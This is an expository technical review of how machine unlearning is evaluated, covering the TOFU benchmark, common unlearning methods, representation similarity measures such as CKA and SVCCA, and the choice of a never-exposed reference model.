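# Do unlearned models come to resemble models that never saw the forgotten data? Comparing their internal representations

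## What is being compared, and why are the model's answers not enough?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a machine-learning model after training. People want this for different reasons. European privacy law lets individuals withdraw their data, authors sue over copyrighted books, and some developers want to remove knowledge of dangerous pathogens from a model before releasing it to the public. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) begins with an email from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records on half a million people. The Biobank told researchers to stop using the records of some participants who had withdrawn. Researchers could easily delete the records, but they had already trained thousands of classifiers on Biobank data.

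Retraining a model from scratch without the withdrawn data is the certain way to remove that data's influence. Doing this on request costs too much for a large model, so unlearning methods adjust the trained model instead, usually with a little further training. The obvious way to check whether the adjustment worked is to ask the model about the deleted material. Another is to compare its internal representations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, with those of a model that never saw the data.

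### Two hundred invented authors

The benchmark TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) is a convenient example. To build it, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. For example, one question is what genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in, and the answer is historical fiction. They then fine-tuned (further trained) two existing language models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and remember the rest. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language-model unlearning.

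The questions about the authors to be forgotten form the forget set, and the rest of the training data forms the retain set. The original model, which some papers call the full model, is fine-tuned on all 200 authors. Applying an unlearning method to it produces the unlearned model. The retrained model is trained the same way as the original but only on the retain set, so its training never includes the forgotten authors. In TOFU, this means repeating only the fine-tuning, from the same starting model, which takes little enough compute to be practical.

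A looser term will also be useful. A never-exposed model is any model whose training left out the forget set, whatever its recipe. Llama-2-7B before fine-tuning qualifies, since nobody had invented Carmen Montenegro yet. Whichever model serves as the yardstick for the unlearned one is the reference model. (Papers on the method NPO, described below, use "reference model" for the original model, which can confuse.)

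Because the authors are fictitious, the experimenters know exactly where the model's information about them came from, and they can also test a model that has none. Maini and colleagues scored answers with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before fine-tuning, when it had no information about any of these people, and 0.98 after. The 0.36 presumably reflects lucky guesses and answers that repeat words from the question. So a model that scores zero on the forget set answers differently from one that never saw it.

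### What would count as forgetting

The term "machine unlearning" dates to Cao and Yang's 2015 paper, *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. By their standard, unlearning is complete if the altered system gives the same predictions as a system retrained without the data. Because training often involves chance, they required only that the altered system match the predictions of one of the systems that retraining could produce.

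Ginart and colleagues turned the idea into a formal definition. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $D$ the dataset and $D_{-i}$ the dataset without its $i$-th point. A deletion operation $R_A$ takes the dataset, the trained model and the index $i$, and returns a new model. It counts as deletion if

$$R_A(D, A(D), i) \;=_d\; A(D_{-i}),$$

where $=_d$ means "equal in distribution". Two retraining runs with different random seeds give two different models, so the target is the whole spread of models that retraining could yield.

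This requirement applies to the whole model, including its internals. If the two distributions of models match, then so do the distributions of anything computed from them, including activations and answers. But exact equality is out of reach for large networks. The usual relaxation requires only a small distance between the distributions, so someone has to choose how to measure it. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) describes the relaxed goal as similar outputs. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) allows a distance between parameters or between behaviours, and requires only that the baseline be retraining without the forget set. Comparing activations falls between comparing parameters and comparing behaviours.

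### Layers, activations and the prediction head

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed in training, and passes a new list, called activations, to the next layer. A layer's activations for a given set of inputs are its representation of those inputs. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, and each one produces a list of 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text.

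After the last layer, the prediction head turns the final list into 32,000 scores, one for each token that could come next. The scores then become probabilities. Image classifiers end the same way but with far fewer scores. ResNet-18, a small standard network, turns a final list of 512 numbers into ten scores when it sorts photographs into ten classes. The layers compute the activation $h(x)$ from the input $x$, and the head $g$ computes the scores from the activation, so $f(x) = g(h(x))$.

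### How the methods work

Retraining defines the goal, and the cheap methods try to approach it by other routes. These are the ones in common use for language models:

- Gradient ascent (GA) runs training in reverse on the forget set: it adjusts the weights so that the correct answers become less likely.
- GradDiff, short for gradient difference, does the same while training normally on the retain set.
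- NPO (negative preference optimization), from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, treats each forget-set answer as a rejected answer and pushes its probability below the level that the original model gave it.
- SimNPO, from Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, drops NPO's comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the answer.
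- The "I don't know" methods (IdkNLL and IdkDPO) train the model to reply to forget-set questions with some version of "I do not know the answer".
- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on the activations directly. It pushes those for forget-set text towards a random vector and holds those for retain-set text near their original values, as *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) sets out. It comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, where an early version goes by the name CUT.

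For image classifiers, where the forget set is often a whole class of pictures:

- SCRUB trains a copy of the original model to disagree with the original on forget-set images and agree with it on the rest.
- SSD (selective synaptic dampening) finds the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the other data and shrinks them, with no further training.
- Amnesiac, in the form that most comparisons run, gives the forget-set images random wrong labels and trains on them briefly.
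- SalUn (saliency unlearning) picks out the weights to which the forget set is most sensitive and changes only those, usually by training on random labels.

The difference between GA and NPO will matter later, and it comes down to one factor. Both push along the same gradient for each forget-set answer, but NPO multiplies the push by

$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{orig}}^{\beta}},$$

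where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the current model gives the answer, $\pi_{\text{orig}}$ the probability that the original gave it, and $\beta$ a setting. At the start the two probabilities are equal and $w = 1$, the same as GA. With $\beta = 1$, once the answer has become a tenth as likely as it was, $w$ has dropped to about 0.18. GA has no such brake. It pushes on long after the answer has become improbable, and Zhang and colleagues found that it soon wrecks the model, which ends up producing gibberish.

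Yoon and colleagues would not call most of the language-model methods unlearning, because these methods don't give any assurance that the resulting model will resemble a retrained one. They classify GA and NPO as suppression of outputs, RMU as obfuscation, and the "I don't know" methods as refusal. Their objection to the label is fair, but whether the resulting models resemble retrained ones anyway has to be measured.

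### Three comparisons

With three models there are three pairs, and each pair answers a different question.

Comparing the unlearned model with the original measures how much the method changed the model, but not whether the change was the right one. For example, according to Zhang and colleagues, gradient ascent (GA) may at first move the model towards the retrained one, but then moves it away without limit. The model is therefore further from the original when it has become useless than when it was closest to the retrained model.

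Comparing an unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten data shows whether unlearning changed the model in the way that leaving out the data would have. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) distinguishes this comparison from measuring the unlearned model's distance from the original, which shows only how much the model changed.

The remaining comparison, between the original and retrained models, shows how much there was to remove. The 20 authors to be forgotten are a small part of the 200 in the fine-tuning data, and fine-tuning is a tiny part of Llama-2-7B's training. Suppose the original and retrained models have a similarity of 0.97 out of 1 at some layer. An unlearned model that also scores 0.97 against the retrained one may not have changed at all. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) accounts for this by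 first measuring the gap between the original and retrained models at each layer, then measuring how much of that gap the unlearned model has closed.

### What the answers can show

TOFU's own measure, forget quality, is about as good as a test based on answers gets, because it uses the retrained model. For each question $q$ it takes a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and five wrong answers $\hat a$ in the same form ("Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Romance"). It then computes the truth ratio

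$$R = \frac{\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where the exponents correct for the length of each answer. A ratio far below 1 means that the model strongly favours the truth. Collect the ratios for all forget-set questions from the unlearned model and from the retrained model, and a standard statistical test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) gives the probability of a difference at least this large if both collections came from the same distribution. That p-value is the forget quality. Between a Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on everything and one fine-tuned without the 20 authors, Maini and colleagues got about $2 \times 10^{-19}$, so in the answers there was plenty to remove.

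When they published, none of the four methods they tried did well by this standard. Even with only two authors to forget, no model got past a p-value of 0.05. NPO improved matters a good deal a few months later. (A high p-value is still only a failure to find a difference, and two authors supply just 40 questions in which to find one.)

Many later evaluations are weaker than this. Yoon and colleagues note that several papers use TOFU without its retrained model and count unlearning as a success when the model fails to reproduce the correct answer. A model can pass that test by refusing every question or by producing nonsense. When asked what comes next in an invented writer's career, an unlearned Llama in the TOFU experiments produced a few plausible words and then "running running running". A model that was never trained on data about the writer would presumably have made up a fluent answer.

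### Equal answers, different activations

Even if an unlearned neural network gives the same answers as a retrained one on every question, it may not be the same model, as Yong and colleagues show in a short proof. Cao and Yang wrote that if the predictions agree for every possible input, nobody could discover that the deleted data had ever been in the system, even by examining its features and its model. That is correct for many of the systems they had in mind, which learn from a handful of sums over the training data. Subtracting one person's contribution from each sum gives the same model that retraining would give.

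Their theorem states that an unlearned model can give exactly the same outputs as a retrained model on the whole training set while its activations on the forget set or the retain set have a different distribution. To construct such a model, let the prediction head be a matrix $W$, so that the scores are $W h(x)$. Assume that there is some vector $z_0$, other than zero, with $W z_0 = 0$. The head cannot register this vector. Now take the retrained model and add $z_0$ to its activation for every forget-set input, leaving the retain set alone. The scores on the forget set become

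$$W(h(x) + z_0) = W h(x) + W z_0 = W h(x),$$

which is what they were before. The activations have all moved by $z_0$.

A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers and the head uses only the first, so $W = (1, 0)$. If the retrained model's activation for the Carmen Montenegro question is $(0.4, 1)$, the head outputs 0.4. Adding $z_0 = (0, 5)$, which the head maps to zero, gives the unlearned model's activation, $(0.4, 6)$, and the head again outputs 0.4. No list of questions, however long, will distinguish the two models, but anyone who can read the second coordinate can tell them apart.

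In this construction, such a reader would learn only that the question belongs to the forget set, since every forget-set question gets the same shift. Some similarity scores miss this shift. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), the usual one, subtracts the average activation before comparing, so it would give a perfect score on forget-set questions alone. But the shift doesn't have to be the same for every question. If it were $(0, 5)$ for every forgotten author who writes historical fiction and $(0, -5)$ for every one who writes romance, the answers would still match the retrained model's, but the second coordinate would reveal the genre. Matching answers therefore can't show whether the unlearned model retains a harmless leftover or a complete record of the forgotten fact.

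Yong and colleagues call the theorem modest, which seems right. It proves that such models exist but leaves open whether any unlearning method produces one. Still, there is some reason to expect trouble from methods that train only on answers. When a loss depends only on the scores, its gradient with respect to the final activation is $W^\top$ times some vector, which is always perpendicular to $z_0$. Such training therefore doesn't directly change the activation along directions that don't affect the scores, although those coordinates may still move as a side effect of changes to the weights.

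The number of such directions depends on the model. In a ResNet-18 that maps 512 numbers to ten scores, at least 502 independent directions have no effect on the scores, so the proof applies. Llama-2-7B maps 4,096 numbers to 32,000 scores, so it may well have no such direction, and then the proof as written does not apply to its last layer. Even then, quite different activations in an earlier layer, such as layer 10, can lead to the same prediction after passing through the 22 layers that follow.

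## How does a score such as CKA reduce two sets of activations to one number?

Suppose a tester puts the 400 questions about TOFU's 20 forgotten authors to an unlearned Llama-2-7B and to the retrained one, and records layer 10's output at the last token of each question. The result is two tables, each with 400 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 1.6 million numbers. A similarity score reduces the two tables to one number, and CKA is the usual choice. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA for neural networks, but its common linear form is the same quantity as the RV coefficient, which dates from 1976.

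### Why not compare the numbers directly?

Subtracting one table from the other would work only if column 17 meant the same thing in both models. It doesn't in networks trained separately, because each starts from its own random weights. A feature that ends up in column 17 of one network may end up in column 905 of the other, or spread over hundreds of columns. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) says there is "no natural correspondence" between the neurons of different networks. Even within one network, swapping two neurons, along with the weights that read from them, leaves the network's function unchanged, but subtracting the tables from before and after the swap gives a nonzero difference.

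Models with a common starting point are a partial exception. An unlearned model begins as a copy of the original, so column 17 probably means the same thing in both. TOFU's original and retrained models both start from Llama-2-7B. An image classifier retrained from fresh random weights doesn't share a starting point with the original.

Kornblith and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing inputs with each other inside each model. They check whether questions that are close together in model A are also close together in model B. The dot product of two activations, which is the sum of their column-by-column products, measures how closely they agree. Calculating it for every pair of questions gives each model a 400-by-400 table, with a row and a column for each question and none for the neurons. Neuroscientists had already compared brains this way, because two people's brain scans don't share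 columns either.

### The calculation

Let $X$ hold model A's activations, with one row for each of the $n$ inputs and one column for each neuron. $Y$ holds model B's activations for the same inputs in the same order. (B may have a different number of neurons.) Centre both matrices by subtracting from each column its average over the $n$ inputs. Linear CKA is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\;\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

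Each entry of $Y^\top X$ measures how far one neuron of B and one neuron of A rise and fall together over the inputs. $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ hold the same quantity for pairs of neurons within one model. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ squares all the entries of a matrix, adds them up and takes the square root. Dividing by the two norms keeps the score between 0 and 1. (*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* and *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) both have squared norms in the denominator. That must be a misprint, because the score would then depend on the scale of the activations.)

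The quantity $\|Y^\top X\|_F^2$ compares two 400-by-400 tables, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. It equals the sum of their entry-by-entry products. If each table is treated as one long list of numbers, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. A score of 1 means that the tables are proportional.

Rotating or reflecting all of a model's activations, which includes swapping neurons, leaves every dot product the same and so does not change CKA. Multiplying all activations by the same constant does not change CKA either, because the numerator and denominator change by the same factor. *POUR* (2025), which proposes an unlearning method for image classifiers, justifies its use of CKA partly by noting that training noise and unlearning updates can both shrink or stretch all activations together.

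CKA does not ignore changes that stretch some directions and squeeze others, although the next layer could also compensate for those. An older method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), ignores every reversible linear change. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a score can't tell representations apart once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. With 40 questions, enough for two forgotten authors, and 4,096 neurons, a reversible linear change can turn almost any arrangement of the 40 activations into any other, so CCA would rate practically every pair of models as identical.

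They also tested the measures by training ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. CKA picked the correct layer 99.3% of the time, while CCA and its close relatives did so between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time. On Transformers, the architecture behind language models, all the measures passed this test, so CKA's advantage there is less clear. Matching layers between two normally trained networks is also much easier than detecting that one of them has kept a few facts about one author.

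### Small differences hardly count

Take four inputs and a layer with two neurons. Model A gives the inputs the activations $(3,0)$, $(-3,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Model B gives the first two inputs the same activations but puts the last two both at $(0,0)$, so it can no longer tell them apart. All the columns already average zero, and

$$X^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}18&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y^\top Y=Y^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}18&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

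The score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{18^2}{\sqrt{18^2+2^2}\times 18}\approx 0.994.$$

B has completely lost the distinction between the last two inputs, but this lowers CKA by only 0.006. If B had instead lost the distinction between the first two and kept the one between the last two, CKA would be 0.11.

Suppose that A is the unlearned model and B the retrained one, and that the last two inputs are questions about two forgotten writers whom only a model trained on their biographies could tell apart. A still tells them apart, so unlearning has failed to remove what it was meant to remove, but CKA is nearly perfect. If A were the retrained model and B the unlearned one, the unlearned model would have lost something that the retrained model has, and the score would be the same.

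The reason lies in how CKA weights directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. Call the variance along model A's $i$-th component $\lambda_i^X$, and let $u_i^X$ be the pattern of the inputs' positions along it, scaled to length 1. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite CKA as

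$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i^X\,\lambda_j^Y\,\langle u_i^X,u_j^Y\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_i^X)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_j^Y)^2}}.$$

CKA weights a match between two components by the product of their variances. In the example, the vertical direction holds a tenth of model A's variance (2 out of 20) but gets about 1% of the weight (4 out of 328).

Real networks behave the same way. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted the principal components of a layer in the language model BERT, starting with the smallest. They counted the damage as detectable once the distance between the damaged and intact layers exceeded the distance between two BERTs trained from different random seeds. In BERT's last layer, CKA passed that threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, a simple classifier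 using the layer had dropped from 80% to 63% accuracy at telling positive sentences from negative ones, where guessing gives 50%. The situation in unlearning is similar, because the natural baseline is also the variation between training runs.

Variance is especially concentrated in language models' activations. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran PCA on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for a forget set and found that the first few components hold the overwhelming majority of the variance. Gradient ascent and the other unlearning methods they tried mostly changed those few and left the many minor components largely as they were. So CKA responds strongly to the changes these methods make and barely registers the minor components. Their theory predicts, though, that the expected squared change along each component is roughly proportional to its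 variance, so a minor component may change about as much for its size as a major one does. CKA would still barely register that change, because it weights components by absolute variance.

### Shifts that vanish and shifts that swamp everything

Centring also prevents CKA from detecting a constant shift, such as the forget-set shift in Yong and colleagues' proof. Adding $(0,5)$ to all four of model A's activations gives $(3,5)$, $(-3,5)$, $(0,6)$ and $(0,4)$. Their average is now $(0,5)$, and subtracting it restores the old numbers. On the forget set alone, CKA between the old and new versions is therefore exactly 1.

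Without centring, the score would be 0.17. Some papers, including *POUR* and the one by Yong and colleagues, print the formula without the centring step, so it is worth checking whether a published score was computed with centring. Kornblith and colleagues also omit the step in places, but they state that they have already centred the columns.

The score changes if the comparison also includes four retain-set inputs that start with the same activations as the forget-set inputs but do not shift. Centring can no longer remove the shift, because only half of the inputs have moved. CKA drops from 1 to 0.56, even though the inputs within each set keep the same positions relative to each other.

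Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far this can go. Divide the inputs into two groups, of which the smaller, $S$, makes up a fraction $\rho$. Then move one group further and further from the other in any direction. CKA between the original activations and the altered ones approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}\cdot\sqrt{d},$$

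where $\bar x_S$ is the average of the smaller group before the move (measured from the overall average), $\overline{\|x\|^2}$ is the average squared length of all the activations, and $d$ is the number of dimensions the activations effectively occupy. That number is usually far below the number of neurons. If the forget set is a tenth of the inputs, as with 20 of TOFU's 200 authors, the first factor is 1/9. If the smaller group is a single outlier among 10,000 inputs, it's about 1/10,000.

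They confirmed this on a small classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. They moved the activations of one class away from the rest without crossing the boundaries between classes, so one simple classifier could still sort both the old and the new activations into classes with over 90% accuracy. CKA between the old and new activations fell to nearly zero. Moving the activations of a single image out of tens of thousands had the same effect, though they had to be moved much further.

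This weakness matters for unlearning because the methods are more or less designed to shift the forget set's activations and leave everything else in place, as RMU does explicitly. A low CKA on mixed inputs may therefore reflect only that one large shift, while a high CKA on the forget set alone may hide it. Scoring the forget set and the retain set separately, as Yong and colleagues do, avoids the misleading low score but not the misleading high one.

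### Few inputs, many neurons

CKA also tends to be high when there are few inputs and many neurons, even if the two models have nothing in common. The diagonal of each 400-by-400 table holds every input's dot product with itself, which is always positive. With thousands of neurons, unrelated activations are nearly at right angles, so the other entries are close to zero. The two tables therefore resemble each other, because both have large values only on the diagonal.

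Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for matrices of pure random numbers. When both have $P$ columns and $N$ rows, it comes to

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{P}{P+N+1}.$$

For random activations, the formula gives a score of 0.91 with 4,096 neurons and 400 questions, and 0.99 with 40 questions. With 512 neurons and the 5,000 training images of one CIFAR-10 class, it gives only 0.09. The inflation is much smaller in a real model, because its activations aren't random and a few components hold most of their variance, but it still makes some comparisons unfair. The same formula gives 0.53 for TOFU's 3,600 retain-set questions, so a model could seem to match the retrained one better on the forget set than on the retain set just because the forget set is smaller.

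The debiased version of CKA corrects this by leaving out the diagonal and adjusting the centring to match. Its scores run from −1 to 1, and unrelated activations score about 0. Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix with others of up to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while the debiased version stayed near zero.

They also recommend shuffling the rows of one matrix as a check, so that question 1 in one model lines up with, say, question 212 in the other. Any similarity that remains has nothing to do with the questions. When they compared image classifiers with brain recordings, shuffling lowered the ordinary score slightly for one kind of recording and not at all for the other. The debiased score for the shuffled data was zero.

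### A score without a direction

Even an unbiased score can't show what kind of difference it has found. *Probing Representation Forgetting* makes this criticism for continual learning, where a model learns one task after another. A fall in CKA may mean that the model now handles an earlier task either worse or better. In unlearning, a score of 0.8 against the retrained model may come from leftover knowledge or from damage done in removing it. The paper instead uses linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from the activations. A probe can show whether a fact has become easier or harder to read, but only for the fact it was trained on.

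High scores can also mislead. Davari and colleagues compared a properly trained CIFAR-10 network with one that had memorised random labels and with an untrained one. CKA was fairly high for both pairs in the early layers, although the features there looked drastically different and were not equally useful. They then trained a network to keep its answers while pushing the CKA scores between its own layers towards a target. They made the grid of scores show a Christmas tree and a goblin, and accuracy, which started at 85.9%, never fell below 85.3%.

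Davari and colleagues manipulated CKA scores deliberately, and they write that they don't mean to cast doubt on CKA in general. Their warning applies most to models whose training was unknown or uncontrolled. It would also apply to an unlearning method that trained directly for high CKA with some reference model, since that could raise the score without removing anything.

### What other measures catch

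Davari and colleagues advise using several measures and interpreting each result by the kind of similarity it captures. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) groups common measures by what they disregard. The CCA family ignores linear transformations, whereas Procrustes distances allow only a more limited kind of alignment.

**SVCCA** (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) first keeps just enough principal components of each model's activations to explain a set share of the variance, often 99%. It then finds pairs of directions, one in each model, along which the activations correlate most strongly, and averages the correlations. Each pair has equal weight, regardless of how much variance it explains. SVCCA can therefore detect a change in a minor component that barely affects CKA, as long as the first step keeps that component.

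**Orthogonal Procrustes distance** rotates one model's activations onto the other's as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains. Like CKA, it gives more weight to large components, but less steeply. In Ding and colleagues' deletion test, it detected the deletion after 85% of the components had gone, when the classifier's accuracy was down to 70%. A weighted relative of SVCCA detected it after 55%, at 75% accuracy, but this measure was too sensitive. It put the seventh layers of two BERTs further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of the same BERT. Ding and colleagues found Procrustes the most consistent across their tests, although CKA was slightly better at tracking depth in the network. No measure predicted well how models would perform on the hardest unfamiliar data.

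The table below shows how these measures differ on the four-input example. SVCCA keeps 99% of the variance, and the Procrustes distance is rescaled so that 1 means identical.

| Change to model A's activations | CKA | SVCCA | Procrustes | Movement of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the last two inputs both at $(0,0)$ | 0.994 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Use the second neuron to separate the first two inputs from the last two, with the same variance | 0.988 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0 |
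| Add $(0,5)$ to all four inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The SVCCA score falls when a model replaces a minor distinction with a different one, but not when the model deletes the distinction, because SVCCA compares only as many directions as remain in the model with fewer. The constant shift changes none of the three similarity scores.

**Shift cosines** go after the shift itself. Yong and colleagues take the average activation over a set of inputs $S$ and record how it moves from the original model $o$ to the unlearned model $u$:

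$$\Delta_{o\to u}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}h_u(x)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}h_o(x).$$

They do the same for the move from the original to the retrained model $r$, then compute the cosine of the angle between the two moves. A cosine of 1 means that unlearning moved the average in the same direction as retraining did, though perhaps not as far.

This only makes sense if each column means the same thing in all three models. In Yong and colleagues' main experiment, the original and retrained networks both started from weights pretrained on another set of photographs, which presumably keeps the columns roughly aligned. The cosine also tends to be positive even when the end points are unrelated, because both moves start from the same place. Suppose the original average is $(1,0,0)$ and the two end points are $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, which are orthogonal. The moves are $(-1,1,0)$ and $(-1,0,1)$,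 and their cosine is 0.5. Averaging also hides shifts that cancel out, such as opposite shifts for two genres, whereas CKA would reflect them if they were large enough.

Yong and colleagues also compute CKA separately along the direction in which retraining moved the average activation and at right angles to it. Along a single direction, CKA is the squared correlation between the two models' activations, so larger directions no longer outweigh a small but relevant one.

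**PCA measures** can also compare activations, and *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) applies them to each layer of a language model before and after unlearning. PCA similarity compares the two models' leading components, typically by the cosine of the angle between them. PCA shift measures how far the activations have moved along those components. The mean PCA distance summarizes the change by representing each layer as a point defined by the first two components, then averaging the distance between the points before and after unlearning over all layers.

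These measures detect rotations, which CKA ignores by design. If unlearning rotated the activations of layer 10 without changing the later layers, CKA between the old and new activations at layer 10 would be 1, even though layer 11 could no longer process its input correctly. The PCA measures share CKA's main weakness, because they depend only on the largest components.

**Nearest-neighbour overlap** ignores large distances. For each input, it lists the $k$ closest other inputs in each model and counts how many appear on both lists. For example, suppose two models are given eight questions, two about each of four writers (two novelists and two poets). Model A puts the novelists' questions at 10 on the first neuron and the poets' at −10. Its second neuron, at 1 or −1, keeps each writer's two questions together. Model B separates novelists from poets in the same way, but its second neuron pairs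 each question with one about the other writer in the same group. CKA between the two models is 0.9999, but their nearest-neighbour overlap with $k = 1$ is zero.

*RL's Razor* (2025) describes a hybrid, CKNNA, that applies the CKA formula only to pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. The paper's definition leaves out pairs that are neighbours in only one model, so a plain count of shared neighbours detects lost neighbours better.

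Another way to make CKA more local is to replace the dot product with a similarity that fades quickly with distance (a radial basis function, or RBF, kernel). *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found the most local version more sensitive than linear CKA to which images were sampled, and slightly less stable with 30,000 images than linear CKA was with 10,000. This sensitivity is a problem when a forget set has only a few hundred questions. The most local version also did worse in Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test, scoring 80.6% against 99.3% for linear CKA.

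Researchers still haven't agreed on a best similarity measure. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark, tests these measures on cases where the right answer is known, partly to help researchers choose one that suits their application.

The choice of score affects results on unlearning. Yong and colleagues repeated their layer-by-layer comparison of image classifiers with SVCCA in place of CKA. Nearly all models still looked alike in the early layers and differed most in the last layer before the prediction head, but the gap between unlearned models and models retrained without the forget set narrowed. In the last two layers, the SVCCA score for a pair of retrained models was lower than the CKA score, so the unlearned models looked closer to retraining by comparison. Yong and colleagues treat this check as qualitative because it used a single retrained model as its reference.

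They prefer CKA because it scores independent retraining runs as more similar to each other, which makes it easier to see when a model differs from retrained ones. This makes sense for detecting large differences. But the scores are higher partly because CKA gives less weight to the minor components, where retraining runs differ most and where a few surviving facts could also be.

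## Which model can stand for never having seen the data?

A similarity score between an unlearned model and a reference model means little until one knows what the reference has learned. The ideal reference would be the original model without the influence of the forget set and otherwise the same. Training involves chance, so nobody can produce exactly that model, and researchers use one of five main substitutes:

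| Reference model | Starts from | Has it learned the retain set? | Has it learned the forget set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | Random weights | Yes | No |
| Retrained from a pretrained model | The pretrained weights that the original started from | Yes | No, but pretraining may have included similar data |
| Pretrained model before exposure | Random weights | No | No, with the same caveat |
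| Model pretrained on filtered data | Random weights | Yes, except what the filter removed by mistake | Only what the filter missed |
| Original model | Random or pretrained weights | Yes | Yes |

### Forgetting examples or forgetting a subject

The right reference model depends on what the unlearned model should forget. Suppose a photographer withdraws 50 bird photographs from a classifier's training data, which also includes thousands of bird photographs by other people. A model retrained without the 50 can still recognise birds, probably including the ones in those pictures, and the photographer has no reason to object to that. But if the aim is a model that can't recognise birds, the 50 photographs are only a sample of the data to remove, and the reference must be a model trained without any pictures of birds.

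Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, call the photographer's request "untraining" and would keep the word "unlearning" for removing the whole subject. (Most papers use "unlearning" for both.) Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $D$ the training data, $S$ the forget set and $S^{\text{full}}$ all the training examples of the subject. The reference models are then

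$$\underbrace{A(D\setminus S)}_{\text{untraining}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{A(D\setminus S^{\text{full}})}_{\text{unlearning}}.$$

If the forget set contains every example of the subject, these are the same model. This is true in TOFU, where the forget set holds all the training questions about each forgotten author and no other data mention them. It is also true when a classifier trained from scratch has to forget a whole class.

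For dangerous knowledge the two goals differ, since nobody can list every document from which a language model learned virology. Triantafillou and colleagues note that the forget sets in such work may not be part of the model's training data. They also cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods built for untraining failed badly when the forget set held only some of the corrupted examples. For a very general ability, such as detecting edges in pictures, there may be no natural choice of $S^{\text{full}}$, in which case no retrained reference exists even in principle.

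### Ignorance is not zero performance

A model can get an example right without ever having seen it. To measure how much seeing it matters, Triantafillou and colleagues use a memorization score from earlier work by Feldman. For a training example with input $x_i$ and correct label $y_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{x_i\})}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

The last term is how often models trained without the example still predict its label. It is close to zero for a photograph of a cat labelled "chair", because only a model that trained on this mistake would repeat it. For an ordinary photograph it is high. The ResNet-18 in *AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) correctly classifies 95.2% of CIFAR-10's test pictures, none of which it trained on.

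If the forget set consists of ordinary photographs, retraining without them hardly changes the model, so an unlearning method should change almost nothing either. In this case, a comparison with the retrained model can't distinguish a good method from one that does nothing.

A model that never saw the forgotten data still produces informative activations for it. A Llama-2-7B that was never trained on anything about Carmen Montenegro can still infer from the question that she is a writer, and from her name that she may be Spanish or Latin American. Its activations presumably reflect both inferences, so an unlearned model that makes neither has lost something the retrained model has. The method in *POUR* moves the activations for a forgotten class of pictures towards the origin, so that the classifier's predictions become uniform. There is no particular reason to expect this in a network retrained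 without the class, which may well place the pictures near the classes they most resemble.

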